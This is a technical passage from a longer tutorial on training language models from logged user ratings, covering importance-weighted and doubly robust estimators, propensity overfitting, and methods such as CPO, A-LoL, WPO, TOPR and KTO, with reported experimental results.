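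The alternative is to truncate only the number that multiplies the gradient. Le Roux and colleagues show that this is the same as training on an objective in which a weight $w$ above the limit $b$ counts as

$$b\left(1+\log\frac{w}{b}\right).$$

With a limit of 10, the weight of 17,300 is reduced to about 85, and the response still affects training. *RAPID* (2025), a method for small language models, also limits the weights of whole responses, but it trains on batches the model generated recently. A month-old log is harder to use because the target policy may move much further from the policy that produced it.

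Without the weights, the method becomes fine-tuning on responses in proportion to their ratings. With enough data, the trained policy gives each response with probability proportional to its old probability times its approval rate. In the earlier example of brief and long answers, unweighted training would reduce the share of brief answers from 80% to 75%. This would raise the policy's value only from 64% to 65%, while a policy that always gave long answers would reach 80%. The developer could improve the policy further by deploying it, collecting another log and training again.

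Some developers drop the weights because they can't compute them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trains on partial responses from interaction logs, which don't contain the probability ratios needed for an exact correction. Developers can also use feedback that supplies a better answer. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), users correct the model's text, so the developer can fine-tune on the corrected version as well as use the edits as preferences and rewards. Combining these types of feedback gave better policies in tests with simulated users. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) similarly combines shoppers' actions with instructions they gave a deployed agent during the conversation.

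### Lin and colleagues' experiments

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the IPS estimate, a method they call causal preference optimisation (CPO), and on the doubly robust estimate, which they call doubly robust CPO. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

They used three datasets:

- **Hate Speech** has comments from Reddit and Gab, a social media site, with annotators' judgements of whether each comment is hateful. The aim was to write less hateful text.
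- **Hong Kong** has short arguments about the 2019–2020 democracy protests. A program built each text from randomly chosen passages, and readers then rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. The aim was to write more persuasive text.
- **Confounded** is the Hong Kong dataset with the sign of every rating reversed, so that 60 becomes −60.

All the methods started from a model fine-tuned on the dataset's texts without regard to ratings. The comparison included this model and one trained with the direct method. For Hate Speech, the reward model was another Llama 2 7B. For Hong Kong, language models predicted the ratings badly, so the researchers used linear regression on categories of words.

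Each dataset has 2,000 test prompts, made by cutting texts off at random points. Two models completed each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better text. The table shows how often the first model won, with 95% intervals of about ±2.2 percentage points.

| Comparison | Hate Speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| CPO against direct method | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Doubly robust CPO against fine-tuning | 52.4% | 47.7% |
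| Doubly robust CPO against direct method | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| Doubly robust CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

The improvements are small. On Hong Kong, doubly robust CPO did worse than fine-tuning that ignored the ratings, and the interval narrowly excludes 50%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the poor reward model, which may have added more noise than information. They also suggest that training more of the parameters could produce larger gains. The intervals account for variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs.

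It is also unclear how well GPT-4 judges persuasion. The researchers asked 30 people to judge 200 pairs of Hong Kong texts, with about three people per pair. GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.22 versus 0.17), but both levels of agreement were very low. Because people barely agreed on which text was more persuasive, matching their level of agreement is only weak evidence that GPT-4 judges persuasion well.

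### Estimated values and negated outcomes

The researchers also estimated each policy's value. On Hate Speech, the doubly robust estimate was 0.219 for fine-tuning, 0.230 for CPO, 0.244 for the direct method and 0.245 for doubly robust CPO. The Hong Kong figures are more informative. Each estimate there is the sum of the reward model's average prediction and what appears to be the correction from the log.

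| Policy on Hong Kong | Prediction | Correction | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.76 | −0.26 | 24.51 |
| Direct method | 25.01 | −2.75 | 22.26 |
| CPO | 24.72 | +1.25 | 25.97 |
| Doubly robust CPO | 24.89 | +0.27 | 25.16 |

The reward model gave the highest score to the policy that had trained only on its predictions, but after the correction that policy had the lowest estimated value. CPO ranked first both on the estimate and in GPT-4's comparisons. Doubly robust CPO had a higher estimated value than fine-tuning but lost to it in GPT-4's comparisons.

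In the test with negated outcomes, Lin and colleagues checked whether the correction can make training work despite a bad reward model. They trained the reward model on the reversed ratings but kept the correct ones for the importance-weighted part. They then used 600 pairs of texts to compare each resulting policy with one trained by the same method on correct data throughout.

For the direct method, the policy trained on correct data beat the one trained with reversed ratings 54.6% of the time, so the reversed ratings did harm. For doubly robust CPO, it won only 45.6% of the time, so the policy with the reversed reward model was apparently better. Plain CPO uses no reward model, and two separately trained CPO policies were about equal, at 50.5%.

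This supports the claim that the correction protects against a bad reward model, but the theory doesn't predict an improvement. In theory, reversing the reward model should make the gradient noisier and leave its average unchanged. The difference could be chance, since the upper end of the interval is 49.6%. Alternatively, the reversed predictions may have made every logged text look much better than expected. Training would then have resembled stronger fine-tuning on those texts, and fine-tuning had already beaten doubly robust CPO on this dataset.

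### The overlap assumption in Lin's study

Lin and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased when the propensities are known and there is overlap. They argue that the propensities are known in crowdsourced datasets because the researchers decide who reads what. If each reader gets one of 10,000 texts at random, every text has a propensity of 1 in 10,000.

Under this definition, however, every text outside the collection has a propensity of zero. Nearly everything a language model writes is new, so nearly all of its output has no overlap with the collection. If the model gives each token of a 50-token text in the collection a probability of 25%, its probability of writing exactly that text is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the importance weight is about 8 × 10⁻²⁷. The other texts have similarly tiny weights, so the IPS estimate is practically zero however good the model is. A policy that always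 recited the best-rated text in the collection would get the highest estimate.

The paper says overlap is unlikely to be a problem in practice, partly because developers usually fine-tune the model on similar text first. Fine-tuning makes the model write in a similar style, but the proof holds only if the experiment could have shown readers the exact texts the model writes.

In the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the texts and used its probabilities in place of the known propensities. Such a model gives every possible text some probability, so overlap holds in theory. Using it also keeps the weights near 1 at the start of training, because the target policy begins as a similar fine-tuned model. But people wrote the comments in Hate Speech, and a program assembled the Hong Kong arguments, so the guarantee now depends on how well Llama 2 imitates those sources. The model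 may also overstate the probabilities of texts it was trained on.

Random assignment still prevents confounding, so the results show that one can train a language model with these formulas and sometimes gain a little. But they don't test the estimators with true propensities. An assistant's own log is better suited to that test, because the logging policy wrote the responses and the developer can store their probabilities.

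### Methods that keep part of the estimator

Several better-known training methods keep some elements of the importance-weighted gradient and discard others. A-LoL, introduced in *Improving Language Models with Advantage-based Offline Policy Gradients* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023), stays fairly close to the original gradient. It truncates the weight of the whole response to a range around 1 and replaces the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus a prediction of the starting model's reward on the same prompt. It leaves out responses with a negative advantage, so it trains only on responses whose reward is at least as high as predicted.

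The main test used LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. A classifier supplied the rewards, and a larger one scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 51.9 |
| Rewards with truncated weights | 55.1 |
| A-LoL without weights | 56.4 |
| A-LoL with truncated weights | 57.3 |
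| A-LoL with per-token weights | 57.6 |
| DPO | 58.6 |

Replacing rewards with advantages gained 2.2 points, while adding truncated weights to A-LoL gained only 0.9. The weights used the fine-tuned LLaMA model's probabilities as propensities, although a different 52-billion-parameter model had written the responses, so they served more to keep the policy close to its starting point than to correct for which model wrote the data. When people compared the outputs with the dataset's preferred responses, the per-token version won 63% of the safety comparisons and DPO won 53%, but each figure comes from fewer than 50 examples.

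Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) keeps only the numerator of the importance weight. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from DPO and multiplies the loss for each pair by the current policy's length-normalised probabilities of both responses. Because it doesn't divide by propensities, it can use responses from many models whose probabilities nobody recorded, but the responses those models favoured remain over-represented. It also adjusts the weights by comparing each token's probability with what the model would typically give a token it had sampled itself, because otherwise prompts on which the model is confident would count for more.

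Zhou and colleagues trained on 63,000 comparisons of responses from other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 20.6% with DPO and 24.4% with WPO, and Llama 3 8B's was 28.2% with DPO and 33.8% with WPO. Scores on MT-bench, another automated test, hardly differed. New data helped much more than WPO did, as Llama 3 reached 44.2% with plain DPO when trained on new responses from the starting model and GPT-4 Turbo, labelled by GPT-4 Turbo. The better labels may explain part of this gain, but the result suggests that reweighting old responses is a poor substitute for collecting new ones.

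Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives good responses a weight of 1, as in fine-tuning, so the model can still learn from a good answer that has become unlikely. Bad responses keep their importance weight, truncated at 1. If they had a constant weight, training could raise its objective without limit by making them ever less likely. Reducing a response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion would raise the objective as much as reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million. The importance weight makes the updates from a bad response smaller as that response becomes less likely.

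Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on school maths problems. They had the model write 16 solutions to each problem, then trained it on this fixed set with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Unweighted training on both correct and wrong solutions eventually produced mostly unusable output. PPO made little progress, and DPO did better than PPO but not as well as TOPR.

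Full importance weights were as accurate as TOPR under the default settings, despite their enormous variance. Those settings limited the size of each update, and only about a third of the training solutions were wrong. When the researchers raised the limit a hundredfold and used 60% wrong solutions, training with full weights increased the model's share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the starting model. All these results rely on automatic checks of the answers, which are much more reliable than users' ratings.

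Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) moves furthest from the estimator, but it suits a log of single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base it on a psychological theory in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO takes the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference policy's, subtracts a reference point $z_0$, and passes the result through an S-shaped function $\sigma$. For a liked response, training tries to raise

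$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}-z_0\right]\right).$$

For a disliked response, the sign inside the function flips. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly the function levels off, and $z_0$ is a rough estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall.

The S shape keeps long responses from dominating. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the slope of the function is 0.25 when the two policies are identical, and it falls only to 0.20 for the response with an importance weight of 17,300. The slope approaches zero for extreme ratios in either direction, so examples that strongly conflict with the model have little effect on KTO training. This helps if the rating of such an example was a mistake, but the model may fail to learn from it if the rating was correct.

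Ethayarajh and colleagues tested models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the main judge, and found that KTO matched or outperformed DPO. They also tried an offline version of PPO with truncated per-token weights and rewards of +1 and −1. This method is closer to an importance-weighted estimator. It matched DPO on every model except the largest but was sensitive to its settings.

Most of the training data came from splitting preference pairs into one liked and one disliked response, not from users' ratings. The test most like a chat log kept only one response per prompt. In that test, Mistral 7B trained with KTO beat the dataset's preferred responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% when trained with DPO on the full pairs, but the confidence intervals overlap.

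A developer using either KTO or TOPR also has to decide how much weight to give liked and disliked responses. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving liked responses 50% to 60% of the total weight. With 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, each thumbs-up would then count 2.5 to 3.75 times as much as a thumbs-down. In maths experiments with TOPR, accuracy was highest when correct solutions had 10% to 20% of the total weight. Neither range is a safe default for a new log, because the two methods treat bad responses differently and a wrong answer in maths is a clearer signal than a user's thumbs-down.

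## How training exploits the estimator's errors

On the log of 20 ratings for responses A, B and C, the policy that always gives C has the highest IPS estimate, 1.00. But only 30% of users would approve of C, compared with 60% for the logging policy's responses. No mixture of the responses can have a higher estimate, because with a single prompt the IPS estimate for a mixture is the weighted average of the estimates for its parts. A developer who trained on this log until the estimate stopped rising would end up with a policy that always gives C.

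This happens even though IPS is unbiased for every policy the developer could have fixed in advance. In any log, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy, because that policy is one of the candidates. Averaging over all the logs the developer might have collected gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat V(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(\pi)\bigr] \;=\; \max_\pi V(\pi).$$

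The left side is usually larger, because in many logs some other policy gets a high estimate by chance. If the developer collected many logs of 20 ratings and trained on each one, the highest estimate would average about 0.96, although no policy has a true value above 0.70. The true values of the selected policies would average about 0.58. Training would make the system slightly worse on average, while the estimates suggested a large improvement.

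Inflated estimates do harm because differences in variance cause some policies' estimates to be inflated more than others. Swaminathan and Joachims compare a policy close to the logging policy, whose estimate is precise, with one that favours responses the log hardly covers, whose estimate may be far from the true value. Taking the maximum favours the second policy, since a noisy estimate has a better chance of being far too high. They conclude that an unbiased estimator isn't enough for learning. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* also warns that directly maximising IPS or self-normalised IPS is likely to overfit, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

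Comparing more policies also tends to push the highest estimate further above the true value. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true value of 0.60, and their estimates have independent errors, typically of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.76. Training compares far more than 1,000 policies, but all the estimates come from the same log, so their errors are not independent.

### Where the errors come from

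C won because of chance feedback on a rare response. More ratings would solve this in such a small problem. With 2,000 ratings, the typical error in the estimate for always giving C would fall from 0.54 to 0.05, and training would choose B, the best response, about 97% of the time. A larger chat log, however, mostly adds new prompts, each with one response and at most one rating. The developer depends on the model to generalise from one prompt to another, and a model large enough to memorise the log can raise the estimate without generalising.

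Responses missing from the log cause a different error, which depends on how the developer codes the ratings. A missing response contributes nothing to the IPS estimate. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, a missing response is treated as if every user disapproved of it, so training avoids it even when it is excellent. If a thumbs-up counts as 0 and a thumbs-down as −1, a missing response is treated as if every user approved of it. Any policy that avoids every logged response then gets the highest possible estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims note that this policy's estimate also has no variance, so a penalty on variance wouldn't discourage it. More data from the logging policy doesn't correct the error for responses that policy could never produce.

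Wrong propensities also mislead training, however large the log. Suppose the developer recorded C's propensity as 0.01 instead of 0.05. Each rating of C would count 100 times instead of 20, and the estimate for always giving C would average 1.50. Training on a million ratings would favour C as readily as training on 20. When a developer evaluates one fixed policy, some propensities are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Training undermines this cancellation because it raises the probability of responses whose recorded propensities are too low. The developer could detect the mistake in this example from the average weight, which would be 5 instead of 1 for a policy that always gives C.

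The doubly robust estimator adds the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model is right about A and B but predicts 0.9 for C. In the 36% of logs that contain no C, nothing corrects the prediction, so the estimate for always giving C is 0.90 and training will usually choose it. The estimator is still unbiased for that policy. Logs that do contain C lower the estimate, sometimes absurdly far: two thumbs-down for C would bring it to −0.90. But the developer has only one log, and an overestimate in that log isn't offset by an underestimate in a log that doesn't exist. With a language model, almost every new response is missing from the log, so the correction has to come from similar responses or not at all. (The same weakness in ordinary RLHF leads to overoptimisation of the reward model.)

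### Propensity overfitting

A policy can also raise an IPS estimate by raising the importance weights themselves, whatever the ratings are. Suppose a log has two prompts with one response each. Both responses had a propensity of 0.5. A user gave the first response one star and another user gave the second response five. If the target policy gives these responses with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the IPS estimate is

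$$\frac12\left(\frac{\pi_1}{0.5}\times 1+\frac{\pi_2}{0.5}\times 5\right)=\pi_1+5\pi_2.$$

The estimate is highest when both probabilities are 1, where it reaches 6 on a five-star scale. The policy then always gives the one-star response to the first prompt. Both weights have risen to 2, so the two ratings count as four.

If the developer subtracts 5 from every rating, the ratings become −4 and 0, and the estimate becomes $-4\pi_1$. The users' opinions have not changed, but training now lowers the probability of the first response, and the probability of the second does not affect the estimate.

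Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015). The policy fits the propensities, whereas in ordinary overfitting it fits accidental patterns in the feedback. It makes the logged responses too likely if the ratings are positive and avoids them if the ratings are negative. The error in the estimate also has no upper limit. In an example adapted from the paper, each prompt has 1,000 possible responses, of which one earns 2 points and the others earn 1. The logging policy chooses uniformly at random. If every prompt in the log is different, a policy can copy all the logged responses, which gives each a weight of 1,000 and the policy an estimated value of at least 1,000. The policy's true value is about 1, and the best possible value is 2.

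The weights are far larger for text. If each token in a 200-token response had a probability of 50% under the logging policy, the response would have a weight of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ under a policy that always produced it. Training would run into numerical problems or limits set by the developer well before this point, but every step towards reproducing the logged responses raises the estimate.

Self-normalised IPS removes the incentive to increase all the weights together. In the example with two prompts, it gives

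$$\frac{\pi_1+5\pi_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2},$$

which can't exceed 5. Subtracting 5 from the ratings lowers this estimate by exactly 5 and leaves the best policy unchanged. However, the estimate reaches 5 whenever $\pi_1$ is zero and $\pi_2$ is anything above zero. A policy that gives the five-star response 1% of the time gets full marks, although nobody has rated the answers it gives in the other 99% of cases, or any of its answers to the first prompt. The average weight of 0.01 is the only sign of trouble.

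Swaminathan and Joachims tested both estimators on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. The logging policy was a classifier trained on 5% of the data. They simulated feedback by comparing its labels with the correct ones and counting the errors. They coded this feedback once with all values positive and once with all values negative. The table gives the results for TMC, which has 22 possible labels, and LYRL, which has four, averaged over ten runs.

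| Training | Average weight, TMC | Wrong labels per item, TMC | Average weight, LYRL | Wrong labels per item, LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logging policy) | 1 | 3.44 | 1 | 1.46 |
| IPS, positive feedback | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| IPS, negative feedback | 0.00 | 17.31 | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| Self-normalised, positive feedback | 0.94 | 2.07 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Self-normalised, negative feedback | 0.94 | 2.08 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

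With negative feedback, the IPS policy for TMC avoided the log completely and did worse than random guessing, which would get 11 labels wrong. With positive feedback, the weights rose on all four datasets, to an average of 5.35 on one, but the policies still improved on the logging policy. Over-representing the log therefore did much less damage than avoiding it, probably in part because the logging policy was already reasonable, so copying its labels did not do great harm.

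All the policies in the table were trained with restraints, including truncated weights and a penalty on variance, but propensity overfitting occurred despite both. Self-normalising without the variance penalty was not enough to prevent it either. On TMC, the policy trained this way produced 3.61 wrong labels per item, slightly more than the logging policy.

### Subtracting a baseline instead

Another remedy is to subtract a fixed baseline $\beta$ from each rating before weighting it, then add the baseline back:

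$$\hat V_{\beta}(\pi)=\beta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(r_i-\beta).$$

This estimator is unbiased under the same conditions as IPS for any $\beta$ chosen without looking at the log. With a baseline of 3, the ratings in the example with two prompts become −2 and 2, and the estimate becomes $3-2\pi_1+2\pi_2$. The trained policy then never gives the one-star response and always gives the five-star one, as the developer wanted.

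A baseline of 3 works because it lies between the two ratings. A baseline below every rating would bring back the copying, and one above every rating would bring back the avoidance. The estimate is still unbounded. If both propensities were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same policy's estimate would be 13 stars.

Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proves that in large logs self-normalised IPS behaves like this estimator with the baseline set to the target policy's true value. That is seldom the baseline with the lowest variance, which is

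$$\beta^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\,wr)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

An estimator that uses $\beta^*$ is therefore at least as accurate as self-normalised IPS once the log is large enough, but the gain can be tiny. In the first section's example of brief and long answers, the target policy's value is 0.76 and the best baseline is 0.81. With 100 ratings, the typical error is 0.142 for IPS, 0.073 for self-normalised IPS and 0.072 with the best baseline. Jeunen expects larger gains when the policies differ more, but still considers self-normalising a convenient default for very small logs.

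The proof assumes bounded weights and is about evaluating a fixed policy, so it doesn't show which estimator is safer to maximise. The best baseline also changes with the target policy. If a developer estimates the baseline from the training log, training can overfit that estimate too. Estimating the baseline on separate records avoids the resulting bias when the policy is fixed.

### Two theorems about what training is looking for

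The example with two prompts is a special case of two theorems that Lawrence, Pratik Gajane and Stefan Riezler proved in 2017. The theorems describe the policies that maximise each estimate when the choice of policy is unrestricted.

According to the first theorem, if all the feedback is positive, a policy maximises the IPS estimate by giving every logged response with probability 1. If a logged response has a lower probability, raising that probability to 1 increases the record's contribution to the estimate and leaves the others unchanged. The theorem requires that no prompt appears in the log with two different responses, which is nearly true of most chat logs.

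Under deterministic logging, the theorem implies that training achieves nothing. All the propensities are 1, so the estimate can't leave the rating scale, but a policy that gives every logged response with certainty is the old system, at least on the logged prompts. Swaminathan and Joachims saw something similar on LYRL. When they made the logging policy almost deterministic, the trained policy only matched the logging policy's most probable labels.

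Coding a thumbs-down as 0 avoids the worst of this problem, because the theorem covers only feedback above zero. Star ratings from one to five are all above zero, so every response counts as worth copying.

By the second theorem, a policy maximises the self-normalised IPS estimate if it has a nonzero probability of giving at least one top-rated logged response and never gives a lower-rated one. The estimate can't exceed the highest logged rating, and it reaches that limit when all the weight is on top-rated responses.

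Suppose the log contains 640 thumbs-up and 360 thumbs-down. A policy that never writes any of the 360 disliked answers word for word, and writes one of the 640 liked answers once in a million times, has an estimated approval rate of 100%. A language model can easily meet these conditions. It could change one word in each disliked answer and keep the content users objected to, because the estimate depends only on the probabilities of the exact logged responses. With finer ratings, maximising the estimate also rules out good responses. If the best translation in a log scored 0.95 and another scored 0.94, the maximising policy would never produce the second.

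Lowering the probability of a logged response frees probability for other responses, and neither estimate contains information about which unlogged responses should receive it. Where it goes depends on how the model generalises. Lawrence warns that it may go to responses worse than the logged ones, which would make the new system worse than the old one. Stopping training early, when results on separate validation data are best, can keep the policy from reaching the degenerate maximum, but it doesn't control where the freed probability goes during training.

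The paper adds a reward model through the doubly robust estimator, which Lawrence says solves the problem. The reward model scores every possible response, so the estimate rises when the freed probability goes to responses with high predicted scores and falls when it goes to responses with low scores. This works only if the predictions for unlogged responses are good. In the example where C had a prediction of 0.9, training with the reward model would move the freed probability to the worst response.

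### Translation with a deterministic log

This advice is based on experiments in Lawrence and colleagues' translation study. The logs contained 122,000 sentences from TED talks, translated from German into English, and 30,000 from news articles, translated from French. Each system translated every sentence once, and the simulated feedback was the translation's BLEU score against a human translation.

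The researchers first trained on the self-normalised estimate with all propensities set to 1. They then added a reward model, multiplied by a constant $c$:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i \pi(y_i\mid x_i)\,\bigl(r_i-c\,\hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i \pi(y_i\mid x_i)}+\frac{c}{n}\sum_i\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y).$$

With $c=1$, this is the self-normalised version of the doubly robust estimator. The experiments also tested the value of $c$ that should minimise the variance. This value is larger when the feedback varies more strongly with the predictions. The scores below are BLEU scores on separate test sentences.

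| Training | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| None (logging system) | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| With a reward model, $c=1$ | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| With a reward model, best $c$ | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| Human reference translations | 25.58 | 28.08 |

The best method closed about 70% of the gap to training on human translations for TED talks and 40% for news. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the difference to the constant $c$. It averaged 1.35 for TED talks but never rose above 1.14 for news, so on news the method was nearly the same as using $c=1$.

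The researchers repeated the experiment with a logging system that chose its translations at random according to its probabilities. The gains on TED talks were 0.58, 2.04 and 2.09 points for the three methods, compared with 0.67, 1.41 and 2.02 from the deterministic log. They concluded that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice, and attributed this to accidental exploration in such logs, where the same phrase gets different translations in different sentences.

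This explanation is plausible for these systems, which had only 12 to 14 adjustable features. Such a model can't memorise 122,000 translations, and anything it learns from one sentence affects all the others. A language model with billions of parameters has much more capacity to copy or avoid individual responses, so the result may not apply to one.

The study is also a weak test of the theorems. No run used the plain estimate without normalisation, so the study doesn't show how much damage the degeneracy would have caused. No run used the reward model alone either, so it is unclear how much the logged feedback contributed to the gains in the third and fourth rows. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking BLEU against human translations of the validation sentences. A developer with only users' ratings couldn't do this, yet early stopping is one of the main protections against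 a degenerate policy.

The estimates were poor. The researchers used 10,000 randomly logged translations to estimate the BLEU score of the system trained on human translations, and averaged the errors over five logs.

| Estimator | Error on TED talks | Error on news |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised IPS | +4.00 | −7.78 |
| Doubly robust, $c=1$ | +7.98 | +6.63 |
| Doubly robust, best $c$ | +6.07 | +0.95 |

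Most of these errors are several times larger than the improvements from training. Selection did not cause them, because the system under evaluation was fixed. Lawrence and colleagues blame the reward model, a set of ten decision trees that they say tends to overpredict. Its predictions for individual TED sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average. In theory, the logged feedback should have corrected this because the propensities were known, but much of the error evidently remained.

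Training can succeed with such a bad estimate because an error that affects every policy equally doesn't change which policy ranks highest. The successful training in this study is therefore no reason to believe the estimated value of the trained system.

### Semantic parsing with human judges

Self-normalising is awkward for neural networks because the denominator is computed over the whole log, while networks normally train on small batches. The translation study used batches of at least 10,000 sentences, which would be impractical for a large network.

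Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, tried a shortcut they call one-step-late reweighting. They calculate the denominator over all $n$ records with the parameters $\theta'$ from an earlier point in training and hold it constant for a while. For a batch of $m$ records, the objective is

$$\frac{\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} r_i\,\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{\theta'}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

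The test used a parser that turns questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public geographical database. The parser had learned from 2,000 questions with correct queries. It then produced its most probable query for each of 1,000 new questions, and 995 of these queries were valid.

Few people can read these queries, so the researchers converted each one into a short list of plain statements about details such as the town and the type of place it searched for. Nine recruited people marked the statements as right or wrong, with one person judging each query, which took 16 seconds on average. They marked every statement correct for 531 queries.

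The form also allowed more detailed feedback. A wrong statement corresponds to particular tokens in the query, so those tokens can be rated 0 and the rest 1. Training on this token-level feedback raises the log-probability of each token rated 1 and ignores the others. This is essentially fine-tuning on the parts that people judged correct, and the objective is no longer an estimate of the policy's value.

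The researchers also created a larger log of 22,765 queries, simulating the feedback by comparing each query with the correct one. The table gives F1 scores on 2,000 test questions. F1 combines the share of all questions the parser answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. Scores for trained parsers are averages over three runs.

| Training | 995 queries, human feedback | 22,765 queries, simulated feedback |
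|---|---|---|
| None (logging parser) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Fine-tuning on fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Plain estimate, propensities of 1 | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One-step-late reweighting | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token-level feedback | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token-level feedback and reweighting | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method gained one point, a statistically significant improvement over both the logging parser and fine-tuning. The gain is small, roughly 20 test questions, but it came from about four and a half hours of work by people who didn't need to know the query language. Reweighting alone made no difference.

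The seven-point gain in the last column comes entirely from simulated feedback, which contains no human mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct queries gained 5.8 of those points, more than either the plain estimate or one-step-late reweighting. The two methods that did better used token-level feedback, so most of their advantage came from more informative ratings rather than a better estimator. Fewer than half of the simulated queries were entirely correct, and the rest provided no training signal without token-level feedback.

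The reweighting results are harder to interpret because the gradient of Lawrence and Riezler's objective lacks the most important property of self-normalising. They acknowledge that their shortcut loses the formal justification, but say that it keeps the desired properties. In the true self-normalised gradient, raising the probability of one logged response takes weight away from the others, which is why training stops copying badly rated responses. If the denominator is constant, this competition disappears and the gradient for a batch is just the plain gradient divided by a number. The method then changes the size of each step but not its direction.

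Another experiment in the study fits this reading. On the simulated log, token-level training scored 63.85 without reweighting and 63.82 when the denominator was calculated only once, at the start. Updating it once per pass through the log gave 64.26, and updating it four times per pass gave 64.41. The fixed denominator had almost no effect, and the later gains could come from changes in the step size during training. If so, the study provides little evidence that one-step-late reweighting prevents a degenerate policy. Coding wrong queries as 0 and choosing the stopping point on questions with known answers may have done more to prevent one.

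The parser did learn more than to copy its old queries. When someone asked for the closest florist, it had searched for "landuse: retail", but after training it used the correct tag, "shop: florist". Among the test questions that only the best trained parser answered correctly, 90% of the corrections with human feedback involved a tag like this. A correct tag in one logged query can help with many other questions, which is the same accidental exploration that may have helped the translation systems.

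*Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018), a workshop version of the study with the same scores, suggests showing the form to users of the live service. Someone who asked about hotels would then notice if the parser had searched for restaurants, and could mark the mistake. This suits short queries that break down into a few separate claims. A chat user who dislikes an answer for its tone or for leaving something out has no particular token to mark as wrong.

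## Keeping the policy within what the log supports

Unrestrained training on the log of 20 ratings always gives C, because the only user who rated C approved of it. A developer can restrain training by shrinking the largest importance weights, penalising uncertain estimates, or penalising distance from the logging policy. The table shows the mixture of A, B and C with the highest score under each restraint. Percentages are rounded, and the estimates use plain IPS.

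| Restraint | A | B | C | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Weights clipped at 5 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Propensities raised to at least 0.15 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Square root of each weight | 73% | 16% | 12% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Variance penalty of one standard error | 76% | 16% | 8% | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.5 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
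| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 25% | 7% | 67% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared penalty, strength 0.1 | 70% | 16% | 14% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Logging policy, for comparison | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Most of the restraints avoid the disaster but don't improve on the logging policy. Only one leads to B, the best response, and that is partly luck.

### Limits on the weights

Clipping is another name for truncating the weights, here at a limit $M$:

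$$\hat V_M(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{M,\,w_i\}\,r_i.$$

If the limit is 5, C's weight reaches it when the policy gives C 25% of the time. Giving C more often adds nothing to the estimate, so training assigns the other 75% to B, which has the next-highest approval rate in the log. The resulting policy has an estimated value of 0.75, but its true value is 0.60, the same as the logging policy's.

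A lower limit wouldn't help. For any limit between 1 and 5, the best policy gives B three times as often as C, and that combination happens to be worth the same as A. Above 5, C starts to displace B, and the true value falls to 0.50 with a limit of 10 and to 0.30 with a limit of 20.

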